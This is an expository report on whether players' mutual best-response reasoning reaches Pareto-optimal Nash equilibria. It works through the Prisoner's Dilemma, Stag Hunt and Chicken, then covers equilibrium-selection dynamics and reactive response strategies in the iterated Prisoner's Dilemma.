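# Whether mutual best-response reasoning reaches Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria

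## Best responses, equilibria and Pareto optimality

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a combination of choices in which each player does as well as possible given what the others are doing. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other possible outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Even players who reason carefully about each other often fail to meet both standards, and whether they succeed depends on what each player assumes about the others.

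Part of the difficulty is that "best response" and "Pareto-optimal" can each be understood in more than one way. A player's best response depends on what he assumes will happen to the other player's choice if he changes his own. Usually the other player's choice is assumed to stay fixed. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) drops that assumption. Its players realise that equally rational opponents will adopt the same strategy as they do, so nobody considers deviating alone, and selfish players cooperate in games where the standard analysis predicts that they won't. Whether an outcome is Pareto-optimal depends on which alternatives count as possible. The best of all the equilibria can still be worse for everyone than an outcome that is not an equilibrium.

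### The definitions

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) describes a finite game by its players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. The players act independently and form no coalitions. If they play only once and move simultaneously, a pure strategy is an action.

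A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random among pure strategies, with a set probability for each. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side. If both toss their coins, each expects to break even and neither can do better by switching strategy. Payoffs from mixed strategies are expected values, so the payoff numbers must measure how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. They still don't allow one player's gains to be compared with another's, but Pareto optimality doesn't require that comparison.

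A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given behaviour by the others. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. With two players, writing u₁ and u₂ for their payoffs, the profile (s₁, s₂) is an equilibrium if

u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(r₁, s₂) for every strategy r₁ of player 1, and

u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₂(s₁, r₂) for every strategy r₂ of player 2.

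Each line changes only one player's strategy, so none compares (s₁, s₂) with a profile in which both strategies differ. Pareto optimality usually depends on that comparison.

An equilibrium is also a fixed point of the rule "replace each player's strategy with a best response to the other's current strategy", meaning that the rule can leave both strategies unchanged. The rule changes at least one player's strategy in any other profile.

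Pareto optimality is always relative to a set of strategies, as Szopa's definition in *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* (2021) makes explicit, so a profile that is optimal in a small set may not be optimal in a larger one. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal among the four pure profiles. But it is no longer optimal when mixed strategies are allowed, because each player expects about 3.67 if both independently cooperate with probability 2/3. For symmetric games of this type, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) shows that mutual cooperation remains Pareto-optimal with mixed strategies if its payoff to each player is at least the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs.

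An undominated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for which no other equilibrium of the same game is better for one player and at least as good for the other. It need not be Pareto-optimal, because an outcome that is not an equilibrium may still Pareto-improve on it.

### Three games

Three small games cover most of what can happen. In each, both players have the same two actions, and the table lists player 1's payoff first.

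| Game | First action / second action | Both choose the first | Player 1 first, player 2 second | Both choose the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate / defect | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | stag / hare | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | swerve / straight | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they seem to have been interested in the game because they believed it was a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games.

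Let the players cooperate with probabilities p and q. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3pq + 4(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 1 − p + 3q. Cooperating lowers player 1's payoff by one unit, whatever q is, and raises the other player's by three. The best response to every q is therefore p = 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, and as Nash observed, no equilibrium can involve a strictly dominated strategy. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, with or without mixing. It is also the only one of the four pure outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. The lopsided outcomes, 4 for one player and 0 for the other, are Pareto-optimal because any change that helps the exploited player hurts the exploiter. Pareto optimality is a weak standard that does not require fairness, which makes it more striking that mutual defection fails it. Mutual cooperation remains Pareto-optimal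 when mixed strategies are allowed, since 3 exceeds the average of 4 and 0.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4q and hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Stag is the better choice when q is above 2/3, and hare is better when q is below 2/3. The game has three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 8/3. Only the first is Pareto-optimal, and it gives both players the highest payoff in the game.

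In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If one swerves with probability q, the other expects 1 + 2q from swerving and 4q from going straight, so the two choices are equally good at q = 1/2. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each swerves half the time and expects 2. Both would prefer to swerve together and get 3 each, but that is not an equilibrium because either could get 4 by going straight. Szopa analyses a version with slightly different payoffs and also finds that the efficient equilibria give the players unequal payoffs, while the equilibrium with equal payoffs is inefficient.

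| Game | Equilibrium | Payoffs | Undominated equilibrium? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect | 1, 1 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | both hunt stag | 4, 4 | yes | yes |
| Stag Hunt | each hunts stag with probability 2/3 | 8/3, 8/3 | no | no |
| Stag Hunt | both hunt hare | 2, 2 | no | no |
| Chicken | one swerves, the other goes straight (two equilibria) | 1, 4 or 4, 1 | yes | yes |
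| Chicken | each swerves with probability 1/2 | 2, 2 | yes | no |

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. In Nash's terms, a strategy profile Q "counters" a profile P if each player's strategy in Q is a best response to the other players' strategies in P, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

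The proof rests on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. The theorem concerns rules that assign to each point of a region a set of points in the same region. Suppose the region is closed, bounded and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), and each assigned set is convex and nonempty. Suppose also that whenever a sequence of points approaches P, and points in their assigned sets approach Q, Q is in the set assigned to P. Then some point belongs to its own set. Mixed profiles form such a region. The sets of best responses are convex because a player with two equally good strategies does equally well with any mixture of them. They also meet the condition on sequences because payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so if profiles approach P and best responses to them approach Q, then Q is a best response to P.

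If both hunters in the Stag Hunt use the same probability of hunting stag, the best response can be plotted against that probability. The graph stays at 0 until 2/3, rises vertically there because every mixture is equally good, and then stays at 1. It meets the diagonal, where the response equals the probability it responds to, at the three equilibria, 0, 2/3 and 1. Any unbroken graph from the left edge of the square to the right must meet the diagonal at least once, but it may do so several times and at any height.

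In his 1951 paper Nash gave a second proof, based on L. E. J. Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem for continuous functions. For each pure strategy, the proof calculates how much a player would gain by switching to it while the others stay as they are, counting losses as zero. It adds that gain to the strategy's current probability, then rescales the player's probabilities to sum to one. This adjustment leaves a profile unchanged exactly when no player can gain by switching, that is, when the profile is an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who cooperates with probability p gains p by switching to defection and nothing by switching to cooperation, so p becomes p/(1 + p). If both players start from certain cooperation, p falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and tends to zero. Each player's expected payoff, 1 + 2p, falls from 3 to 2 to 1.67 and tends to 1, even though at every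 step each player shifts probability only towards a strategy that would improve their own payoff if the other player did not change.

This also explains why we can't use either proof to identify a good equilibrium. Best responses depend only on how a player's payoff varies with that player's own strategy, so player 1's best responses don't change if we add an amount to player 1's payoff that depends only on player 2's strategy. The term 3q in 1 − p + 3q is such an amount. If we replace it with −3q and do the same for player 2, best responses stay the same and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. But mutual defection is now the best outcome for both players, and therefore Pareto optimal, which it was not in the original game.

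Zero-sum games are an exception because one player's gain is the other's loss, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal. Nash noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold for games in general.

### Three claims about where the reasoning leads

Someone who says that mutual best-response reasoning "works" may mean that it reaches some equilibrium, an undominated equilibrium, or a Pareto-optimal outcome. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

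The fixed-point theorems that prove an equilibrium exists do not guarantee that players will find it by repeatedly responding to each other, as the pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*. Rationality alone does not guarantee it either. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* gives two conditions for an equilibrium: each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs are correct. Reasoning about the other player's rationality helps a player form correct beliefs, but it can still leave many beliefs possible. In Chicken, each driver may go straight because he expects the other to swerve, and each may defend that expectation by supposing that the other expects him to go straight. They then crash, although each responded optimally to a belief that was consistent with the other's rationality. Game theorists call such strategies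 rationalizable. Every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are usually too many rationalizable strategies to yield a clear prediction.

Even players with correct beliefs may be at an equilibrium that is worse for both than another equilibrium, as two hare hunters are. Nash gave a starker example in 1951, a game in which both players get 1 if each picks the first strategy and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second is an equilibrium, because neither can do better alone. He called it an example of instability, which suggests a reason to expect players to leave it, but his definition does not exclude it. The definition of equilibrium also does not determine whether ordinary reasoning favours the stag over the hare, which is a question of selection among equilibria.

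Pareto optimality is stricter still. A Pareto-optimal equilibrium is always undominated, since any equilibrium that improved on it would itself be a possible outcome. But an undominated equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal, as two examples in the table above show. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken is undominated because each of the other equilibria is worse for one driver, yet both drivers would prefer the outcome in which both swerve. Mutual defection is undominated simply because it is the only equilibrium of its game.

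When players choose only actions, the Prisoner's Dilemma refutes the strongest claim, that mutual best-response reasoning always reaches a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. Better beliefs would not change the outcome, because defection is the best response to every belief about the other player's action. A different way of selecting equilibria would not help either, because the game has only one.

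This game is not unusual. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the same payoffs, alongside a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. In that version, two AI agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part of a service, and the overall quality is the lower of the two. Each agent receives the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower number, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by choosing 6 instead. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2.

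Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, argued that equilibria are generally inefficient in games with smooth payoff functions. Intuitively, when an equilibrium lies strictly inside the players' range of options, each player has already chosen his best action, so a tiny change to it barely affects his own payoff but usually has a noticeable effect on the other player's. If each makes a small change in the other's favour, both gain.

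Two questions remain open: whether the reasoning favours the better equilibria in games that have several, and what happens when players choose something richer than an action. On the second, Diffractor objects that the ordinary best response assumes a player can change his decision without the other noticing and reacting, an odd assumption about players who can read each other's plans. If each player instead chooses a response function, a rule for what to do given what the other does, one player's switch to defection may also change the other's action, so the argument that defection is better whatever the other does no longer applies.

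## Which equilibrium ordinary best-response reasoning reaches

The Stag Hunt has a good equilibrium, where each player gets 4, and a bad one, where each gets 2, so it is a useful test of which equilibrium best-response reasoning reaches.

Suppose one hunter is after stag and the other after hare, and each chooses a best response to the other's last action. The order in which they revise then decides the outcome. If the hare hunter revises first, he switches to stag and both keep hunting stag. If the stag hunter revises first, she switches to hare and both keep hunting hare. If they revise at the same time, they swap actions and can keep swapping forever.

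Now suppose each hunter has watched the other for ten hunts and expects him to hunt stag as often as he has so far. If each has seen the other hunt stag seven times, stag has an expected payoff of 2.8 and hare 2.7, so both hunt stag. The observed frequency of stag hunting rises to 8 in 11 and keeps rising. If each has seen it six times, stag has an expected payoff of 2.4 and hare 2.6, so both hunt hare, and the frequency falls to 6 in 11 and keeps falling. A difference of one hunt in ten changes which equilibrium they reach, because in both cases their behaviour confirms their beliefs.

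An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process leads to it. If both hunters start with the same belief about how likely the other is to hunt stag, they reach the stag equilibrium when that probability is above 2/3 and the hare equilibrium when it is below. The mixed equilibrium is at exactly 2/3, and any small disturbance moves the hunters away from it. Hare's basin is twice as wide as stag's, but hare is twice as likely only if all starting beliefs are equally likely. Hunters with a history of successful stag hunts start well inside stag's basin.

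The basins of attraction also depend on how players collect their evidence. In a large population, each hunter might ask two others what they hunted last time and use their answers to estimate the odds that his partner will hunt stag. He then hunts stag only if both say stag, because one out of two is below the 2/3 threshold. If a share x of the population hunts stag now, x² will do so next time. A population that starts at 90 per cent falls to 81, 66, 43, 19 and then 3 per cent. Every hunter is choosing a best response to what he has seen, but the population moves towards the worse equilibrium unless everyone starts by hunting stag.

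### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player. Stag payoff-dominates hare, 4 to 2. Risk dominance compares what the players would lose by deviating alone. A hunter who abandons the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, while one who abandons the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. Here it is hare, whose product is 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 1 × 1 = 1 for stag.

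In a symmetric game like this one, the losses from deviating also determine the boundary between the basins. Stag is a best response when the probability that the other player chooses stag exceeds the loss at the hare equilibrium divided by the sum of the losses, which is 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. The risk-dominant equilibrium, in which both players choose hare, therefore has the wider basin. Hare is also the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action, because its expected payoff is then 2.5, compared with 2 for stag.

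The payoff from the better equilibrium does not by itself affect this calculation. Suppose each hunter receives an extra 100 whenever the other hunts stag. This bonus depends only on the other player's action, so, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it changes no best response. The losses are still 1 and 2, and the boundary is still 2/3. But hunting stag together now gives each hunter 104, while hunting hare together still gives each 2. Because the bonus can be any size, there is no limit to how much the players can lose by settling on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

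The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* explains hare's appeal by its safety. Choosing hare guarantees a player a payoff whatever the others do, whereas aiming for the better equilibrium when others don't can leave him with less. The post adds that no player can unilaterally move everyone to the cooperative equilibrium. A hunter who expects the bad equilibrium may do best by going along with it.

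### What occasional mistakes do

So far history decides which equilibrium the players reach. Work from the early 1990s found that this changes if players sometimes make mistakes.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which the currently more successful strategy spreads while random mutations continually disturb the process. They considered symmetric two-action games with two symmetric strict equilibria, where a player who deviates alone from either one does worse. In large populations, the long-run equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

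It takes fewer simultaneous mistakes to move the group from stag to hare than from hare to stag. Suppose twenty hunters each respond to last period's mix in the whole group but choose the wrong action one time in a hundred. If all are hunting stag, seven must err in the same period to bring the stag share below 2/3, whereas if all are hunting hare, fourteen must err together to bring it above 2/3. A group hunting stag therefore switches to hare about once in 1.4 billion periods, and a group hunting hare switches to stag about once in 3 × 10²³, so the group spends almost all of its time hunting hare. Making mistakes rarer lengthens both waits, but the wait for a switch to stag grows much more.

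Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar result with players who have little information and no common knowledge. Bokrantz describes the model in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (2010) and applies it to a Stag Hunt with the payoffs used here. In each period, one player from each of two groups plays. Each looks at k games drawn at random from the last m and chooses a best response to what the other group did in them. Once everyone has hunted stag for m periods, every sample contains only stag, and stag has become a convention. If players make no mistakes, play is certain to reach a convention as long as they sample a small enough part of the record and from every state some sequence of best responses leads to a pure equilibrium. Stag is more likely to become the convention if players hunt it more often in the first m games.

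With mistakes, no convention is permanent. Young called a state stochastically stable if it keeps a positive probability as the mistake rate ε tends to zero. Suppose each player samples five games. A player at the stag convention switches to hare after drawing two mistaken hares, because three stags in five is below 2/3. A player at the hare convention switches to stag only after drawing four mistaken stags. If later players happen to draw the same mistakes, they switch too, and the new action can fill the record. Leaving stag therefore takes two mistakes, which has a probability of order ε², while leaving hare takes four, which has a probability of order ε⁴. As ε shrinks, the share of time spent at stag goes to zero, whatever the early record was. The result covers every two-player, two-action game with two strict pure equilibria, but as Bokrantz notes, it does not extend to games in general.

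Which equilibrium is reached also depends on details that seem minor. In a variant by Sjaak Hurkens that Bokrantz discusses, players sample with replacement, so the same game can turn up more than once in a sample. One mistake may then overturn either convention, in which case the two transitions have probabilities of the same order and both equilibria keep positive probability in the limit.

The number of mistakes needed to leave each convention determines which one is stable only if mistakes are equally likely in both. Hunters might take more care when their payoffs are higher, and so err with probability ε at the hare convention but only ε³ at the stag convention. With samples of five, the probability of leaving stag is then of order ε⁶, against ε⁴ for leaving hare, so stag becomes the stable convention. But if hunters take more care when they have more to lose from a mistake, they should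 be more careful at hare, where a mistake lowers their payoff by 2 instead of 1.

*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young 2015) describes two standard models of how players make mistakes, the uniform mistakes rule and the log-linear rule. Under the log-linear rule, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected payoff and β measures how reliably the player picks the best action. Players are therefore less likely to make mistakes that lower their expected payoff by more.

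The long-run behaviour of this rule is easy to calculate for a potential game, in which a single function of the action profile, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. The Stag Hunt has a potential of 1 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and 0 when they differ. If one randomly chosen player revises at a time, the long-run probability of each profile is proportional to exp(β × potential). With β = 3, two hunters both hunt hare about 95 per cent of the time and both hunt stag just under 5 per cent of the time. Young points out that in symmetric two-action coordination games the potential is highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which need not be Pareto optimal.

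The weakness of all these results is how long the predicted outcome can take to arrive. On the figures above, twenty hunters who start with stag will hunt it for over a billion periods before mistakes lead them to switch. Over any horizon that matters to them, the outcome depends on their history, and the long-run prediction is irrelevant. In *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, Ellison (2000) ties a convention's long-run stability to how quickly play moves towards and away from it, and finds that change is faster when it can happen through a series of small steps.

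The pattern of who meets whom can supply those steps. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, examined how the way players are matched affects learning in a large population, where experimentation and short-sighted responses again lead towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. If the twenty hunters stand in a ring and each responds only to his two neighbours, one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make hare the best response. When two adjacent hunters err, which happens about once in 500 periods, both stick with hare and their outer neighbours join them. The whole ring is hunting hare nine periods later. A block of stag hunters in a ring of hare hunters, by contrast, shrinks from both ends. Arieli and Young, in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, confirm that convergence can be rapid when people respond only to their neighbours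 in a network, though most of this work concerns very simple games.

People can settle on a convention quickly. Young recounts an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which 24 to 96 subjects met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and earned a reward if they suggested the same name for it. In a typical trial where anyone could meet anyone, one name had displaced all the others by round 24. In a typical trial on a ring, small groups of neighbours had settled on different names by round 10. No name was worth more than another, so the experiment is evidence only about how fast conventions form, not how good they are.

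### Whether the hunters can agree on stag

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out the criterion of risk dominance in a 1988 book, but they gave priority to payoff dominance. They argued that the hunters want the same equilibrium. Each knows that hunting stag together is better for both, and knows that the other knows it too. Each therefore has a reason to expect the other to hunt stag, and the best response is to do the same. On this view, risk dominance matters only when no equilibrium is better for everyone.

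For the argument to work, each hunter must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will act on their shared preference for stag. A hunter who suspects that his partner might play safe has a reason to play safe himself, even if both clearly see that hunting stag together would be better.

Robert Aumann argues in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talking first does not solve the hunters' problem. If they agree on stag and each believes the other, neither has a reason to break the agreement, but the agreement gives them no reason to believe each other. Each hunter wants his partner to hunt stag whatever he plans to do himself, because he then gets 4 instead of 0 if he hunts stag, and 3 instead of 2 if he hunts hare. He would therefore promise stag in either case, and his partner learns nothing from the promise about what he will hunt. A partner who was 60 per cent confident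 that he would hunt stag should be no more confident after the conversation, and should hunt hare.

Aumann's point concerns whether the hunter's partner should trust his promise in the first place. A hunter who expects to be trusted still does best by keeping his word. Experiments suggest that Aumann was partly right. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, had subjects play simple two-player coordination games with and without non-binding communication. Without communication, play converged to an equilibrium that was worse for both players. Communication moved play towards the better one, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs. As Aumann had argued, agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred that their opponent make a particular choice.

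A player who can't persuade a partner by talking can sometimes do so by acting, if he is willing to take a loss. Suppose one hunter responds to the last five hunts, all of which were for hare. The other can hunt stag four times in a row, losing 2 each time, and his partner will join him from the fifth hunt on. He makes up the loss in another four hunts. The models above exclude this because their players choose the best response at each moment and don't try to influence later play. Young defends that assumption for large populations, where one person can rarely change the course of play within a reasonable time. He makes an exception for small, close-knit groups such as villages, although the prominent people best placed to set an example there also have the most to lose if it fails.

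### Where best responses favour the good equilibrium

Mailath and colleagues also found that mistakes lead to the equilibrium that is better for both players in the long run if the two strategies have equal security levels and the earlier conditions hold (a symmetric two-action game, two symmetric strict equilibria and a large population). A strategy's security level is the worst payoff it can bring, which in the Stag Hunt is 0 for stag and 2 for hare.

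Suppose hunting hare also takes two people, so that a lone hunter of either kind gets 0. Deviating alone from stag then loses 4, and deviating alone from hare loses 2. The better equilibrium must have the larger loss, because deviating from either one leads to the same payoff of 0. Stag is therefore a best response whenever the other player hunts stag with probability above 1/3, and it now has the wider basin of attraction.

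The same change removes Aumann's objection. A hunter who plans to hunt hare now wants his partner to hunt hare too, so he has no reason to promise stag, which makes such a promise informative. But the published version of the experimental study, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self Enforcing* (2001), reports that informative communication does not necessarily lead to the better equilibrium.

In the altered game both players always receive the same payoff, which makes it a game of identical interest. Every symmetric two-action game of this kind with two strict equilibria has equal security levels, since a mismatch pays both players the same and is the worst result for either action. Under the log-linear rule, the result extends to any finite number of actions. The common payoff is then itself a potential, because a change in one player's payoff is a change in the common payoff. Young's theorem therefore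 implies the following for two players:

- if they always receive the same payoff,
- if one of them, chosen at random, revises at a time,
- and if that player responds to the other's current action by the log-linear rule,

then as β grows, the long-run probability concentrates on the outcomes with the highest common payoff. These are Pareto-optimal equilibria, since nothing in the game pays either player more. In the altered Stag Hunt with β = 3, two hunters hunt stag together more than 99 per cent of the time.

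Without mistakes, two hunters who start with hare in the altered game will stay with hare, because identical interests do not remove bad equilibria. The exception is a bad equilibrium that a player can leave without lowering their own payoff, as in Nash's game, where players gain only if both pick the first strategy. If players revise in turn and break ties at random, one of them will sooner or later try the first strategy. The other's best response is then to choose it too, and after that neither has a reason to switch.

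When interests only partly coincide, every pure equilibrium may be Pareto-optimal and the players may still fail to reach one. The forum post on the Stag Hunt describes two friends choosing between two pubs, who get 20 and 10 if they meet at one, 10 and 20 if they meet at the other, and at most 2 each if they go to different pubs. Meeting at either pub is Pareto-optimal. But *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that populations whose members respond to samples of different sizes can settle into persistent failure to coordinate. This happens from almost every starting point only in a relatively narrow set of cases, where the game is asymmetric, the two sides prefer different outcomes and enough people base their choice on a single observation. In other cases the failure is only locally stable, so a population has to start near it to end up there.

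## Best responses between response functions

When players in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose response functions instead of actions, defection no longer dominates, and the question becomes which response functions are best responses to each other.

### From acting to shaping the other's reaction

In *Confusions re*, Alex Appel (Diffractor) arranges strategies in a sequence by how much they take into account about the other player, and response functions are one step in it. Let A be player 1's set of actions and B player 2's. An arrow stands for a rule, so B → A is a rule that gives player 1 an action for each action of player 2.

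| Level | Player 1's strategy | What player 1 does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | acts | In Chicken, go straight without looking at the other driver. |
| 1 | B → A | reacts to the other's action | In Chicken, swerve if the other driver goes straight, and go straight if he swerves. |
| 2 | (A → B) → A | chooses an action, knowing how the other reacts | In Chicken, on learning that the other driver reacts as in the row above, throw the steering wheel out of the window. |
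| 3 | ((B → A) → B) → (B → A) | chooses a reaction that shapes the other's action | In the Prisoner's Dilemma, facing someone who picks the best action against any reaction, commit to copying him. |

The driver without a steering wheel gets 4, because the other driver can only swerve or crash. The copier in the last row gets a selfish opponent to cooperate, because the opponent gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

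But a player can also use a reaction to extort. Diffractor's Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third action, setting off a nuclear weapon, which is by far the worst outcome for both. Player 2 commits to setting it off if player 1 defects, and to defecting if player 1 cooperates. Player 1's best response is then to cooperate, so he gets 0 and player 2 gets 4. One level further up, player 1 can choose how he responds to incentives in general. If he is known never to give in to threats, player 2 has no reason to make one.

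These strategies determine actions when the players are exactly one level apart. Suppose player 1 is at level 3 and player 2 is at level 2. Player 1 reads player 2's strategy and picks a reaction. Player 2 reads that reaction and picks an action. Player 1's reaction to that action then determines player 1's own action.

The hierarchy doesn't work when both players are at the same level. If both drivers are at level 2 and each assumes the other will react, both throw away their steering wheels and crash. Diffractor considers giving each player a strategy at two neighbouring levels, but the actions can then be worked out in two orders, which may give different answers. The hierarchy assumes that one player leads and the other follows, so each player also has a reason to try to get a level above the other.

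Diffractor describes an alternative called the metathreat hierarchy, credited to Vanessa Kosoy, in which both players are always at the same level. Each player has a rule that gives probabilities for their next choice based on the other's last one. The players respond to each other repeatedly, and the outcome is the long-run pattern of their choices. Some technical conditions ensure that this pattern is unique. Diffractor says that little is known about the higher levels, but that the level at which players respond to actions is simple enough to solve for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

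### When cooperation pays

The calculation below is original to this report and uses the same payoffs as before. It is a special case of a formula that *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives for any cost and benefit of cooperating.

Two players meet for many rounds and care only about their average payoff. Each responds to the other's last action, cooperating with probability x if the other cooperated and y if the other defected. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls the difference r = x − y "responsiveness". It measures how much more likely a player is to cooperate after the other cooperates than after the other defects. A player who always cooperates (x = y = 1) or always defects (x = y = 0) has a responsiveness of 0, and a player who copies the other's last action (x = 1, y = 0) has a responsiveness of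 1.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. Player 2 cooperates in a share s₂ of rounds, after which player 1 cooperates with probability x₁. After the rest he cooperates with probability y₁. So s₁ = x₁s₂ + y₁(1 − s₂), and the same reasoning applies to player 2, which gives

s₁ = y₁ + r₁s₂ and

s₂ = y₂ + r₂s₁.

The cooperation rates are a fixed point of the two rules, since each rate is the response to the other. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

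s₁ = (y₁ + r₁y₂) / (1 − r₁r₂),

provided that r₁r₂ is not 1. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) contains the same formula and credits it to work that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1989 and 1990.

Player 1's average payoff is 1 − s₁ + 3s₂, as in a single game, so it doesn't matter how often the two happen to cooperate in the same round. This simplification depends on the payoffs: if a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, cooperating would cost 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and the overlap would matter. With the payoffs used here, replacing s₂ by y₂ + r₂s₁ gives player 1 a payoff of

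1 + 3y₂ + s₁(3r₂ − 1).

Player 1's own rule affects this payoff only through s₁. If he raises his cooperation rate by one percentage point, player 2's rate rises by r₂ points, and each of those points gives player 1 three times what he gave up. Cooperating more therefore raises his payoff exactly when r₂ is above 1/3. In general, the threshold is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff the other player gains.

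Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability 0.9 after player 1 cooperates and 0.3 after player 1 defects. Player 1 gets 2.7 by always cooperating and 1.9 by always defecting. If player 2 instead cooperates with probability 0.5 after player 1 cooperates, his responsiveness, the difference between the two probabilities, falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Player 1 then gets 1.5 by always cooperating and still gets 1.9 by always defecting.

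The argument that defection dominates applies to the special case r₂ = 0, in which the other player's behaviour doesn't depend on one's own. But for cooperation to be the better choice, r must exceed 1/3, not just zero. If x and y are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 2/9, so a player who knows nothing about the other's rule will usually do better by defecting.

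The same equations describe a game played once, in which each player correctly predicts the other's probability of cooperating and uses it in place of the other's record. The calculation therefore doesn't require repetition, but it does require each player's behaviour to be linked in some way to the other's.

### Which rules are best responses to each other

Suppose both players have x = 1 and a y between 0 and 2/3. Their responsiveness is 1 − y, which is above 1/3, so each wants to cooperate as much as possible. The two equations give s₁ = s₂ = 1, so both always cooperate and each gets 3. If y is 1/2, a player who switches to permanent defection gets only 2.5. If y were 0.8, the same switch would bring 3.4, and cooperation would collapse because the players forgive too easily.

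Now suppose both players have y = 0 and an x below 1/3. Their responsiveness is x, which is too low to make cooperation worthwhile, and the equations give s₁ = s₂ = 0. Both players always defect and get a payoff of 1. If x is 0.2, a player who switches to permanent cooperation gets only 0.6.

Both kinds of pair are therefore Nash equilibria of the response game, in which players choose rules instead of actions. Moving to response functions adds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium to a game that had none, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Like the hunters, the players now have the problem of reaching the better equilibrium.

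There are also equilibria in between. If a player's responsiveness is exactly 1/3, the other gets the same payoff whatever he does. When both players use such rules, neither can gain by changing, and player 1 gets 1 + 3y₂ while player 2 gets 1 + 3y₁. Each y can range from 0 to 2/3, so each payoff can range from 1 to 3. For example, if player 1 uses x = 1/3 and y = 0, and player 2 uses x = 1 and y = 2/3, then player 1 cooperates in a quarter of the rounds and gets 3, while player 2 cooperates in three quarters and gets 1. Both would do at least as well under mutual cooperation, but neither can reach it by changing only his own rule.

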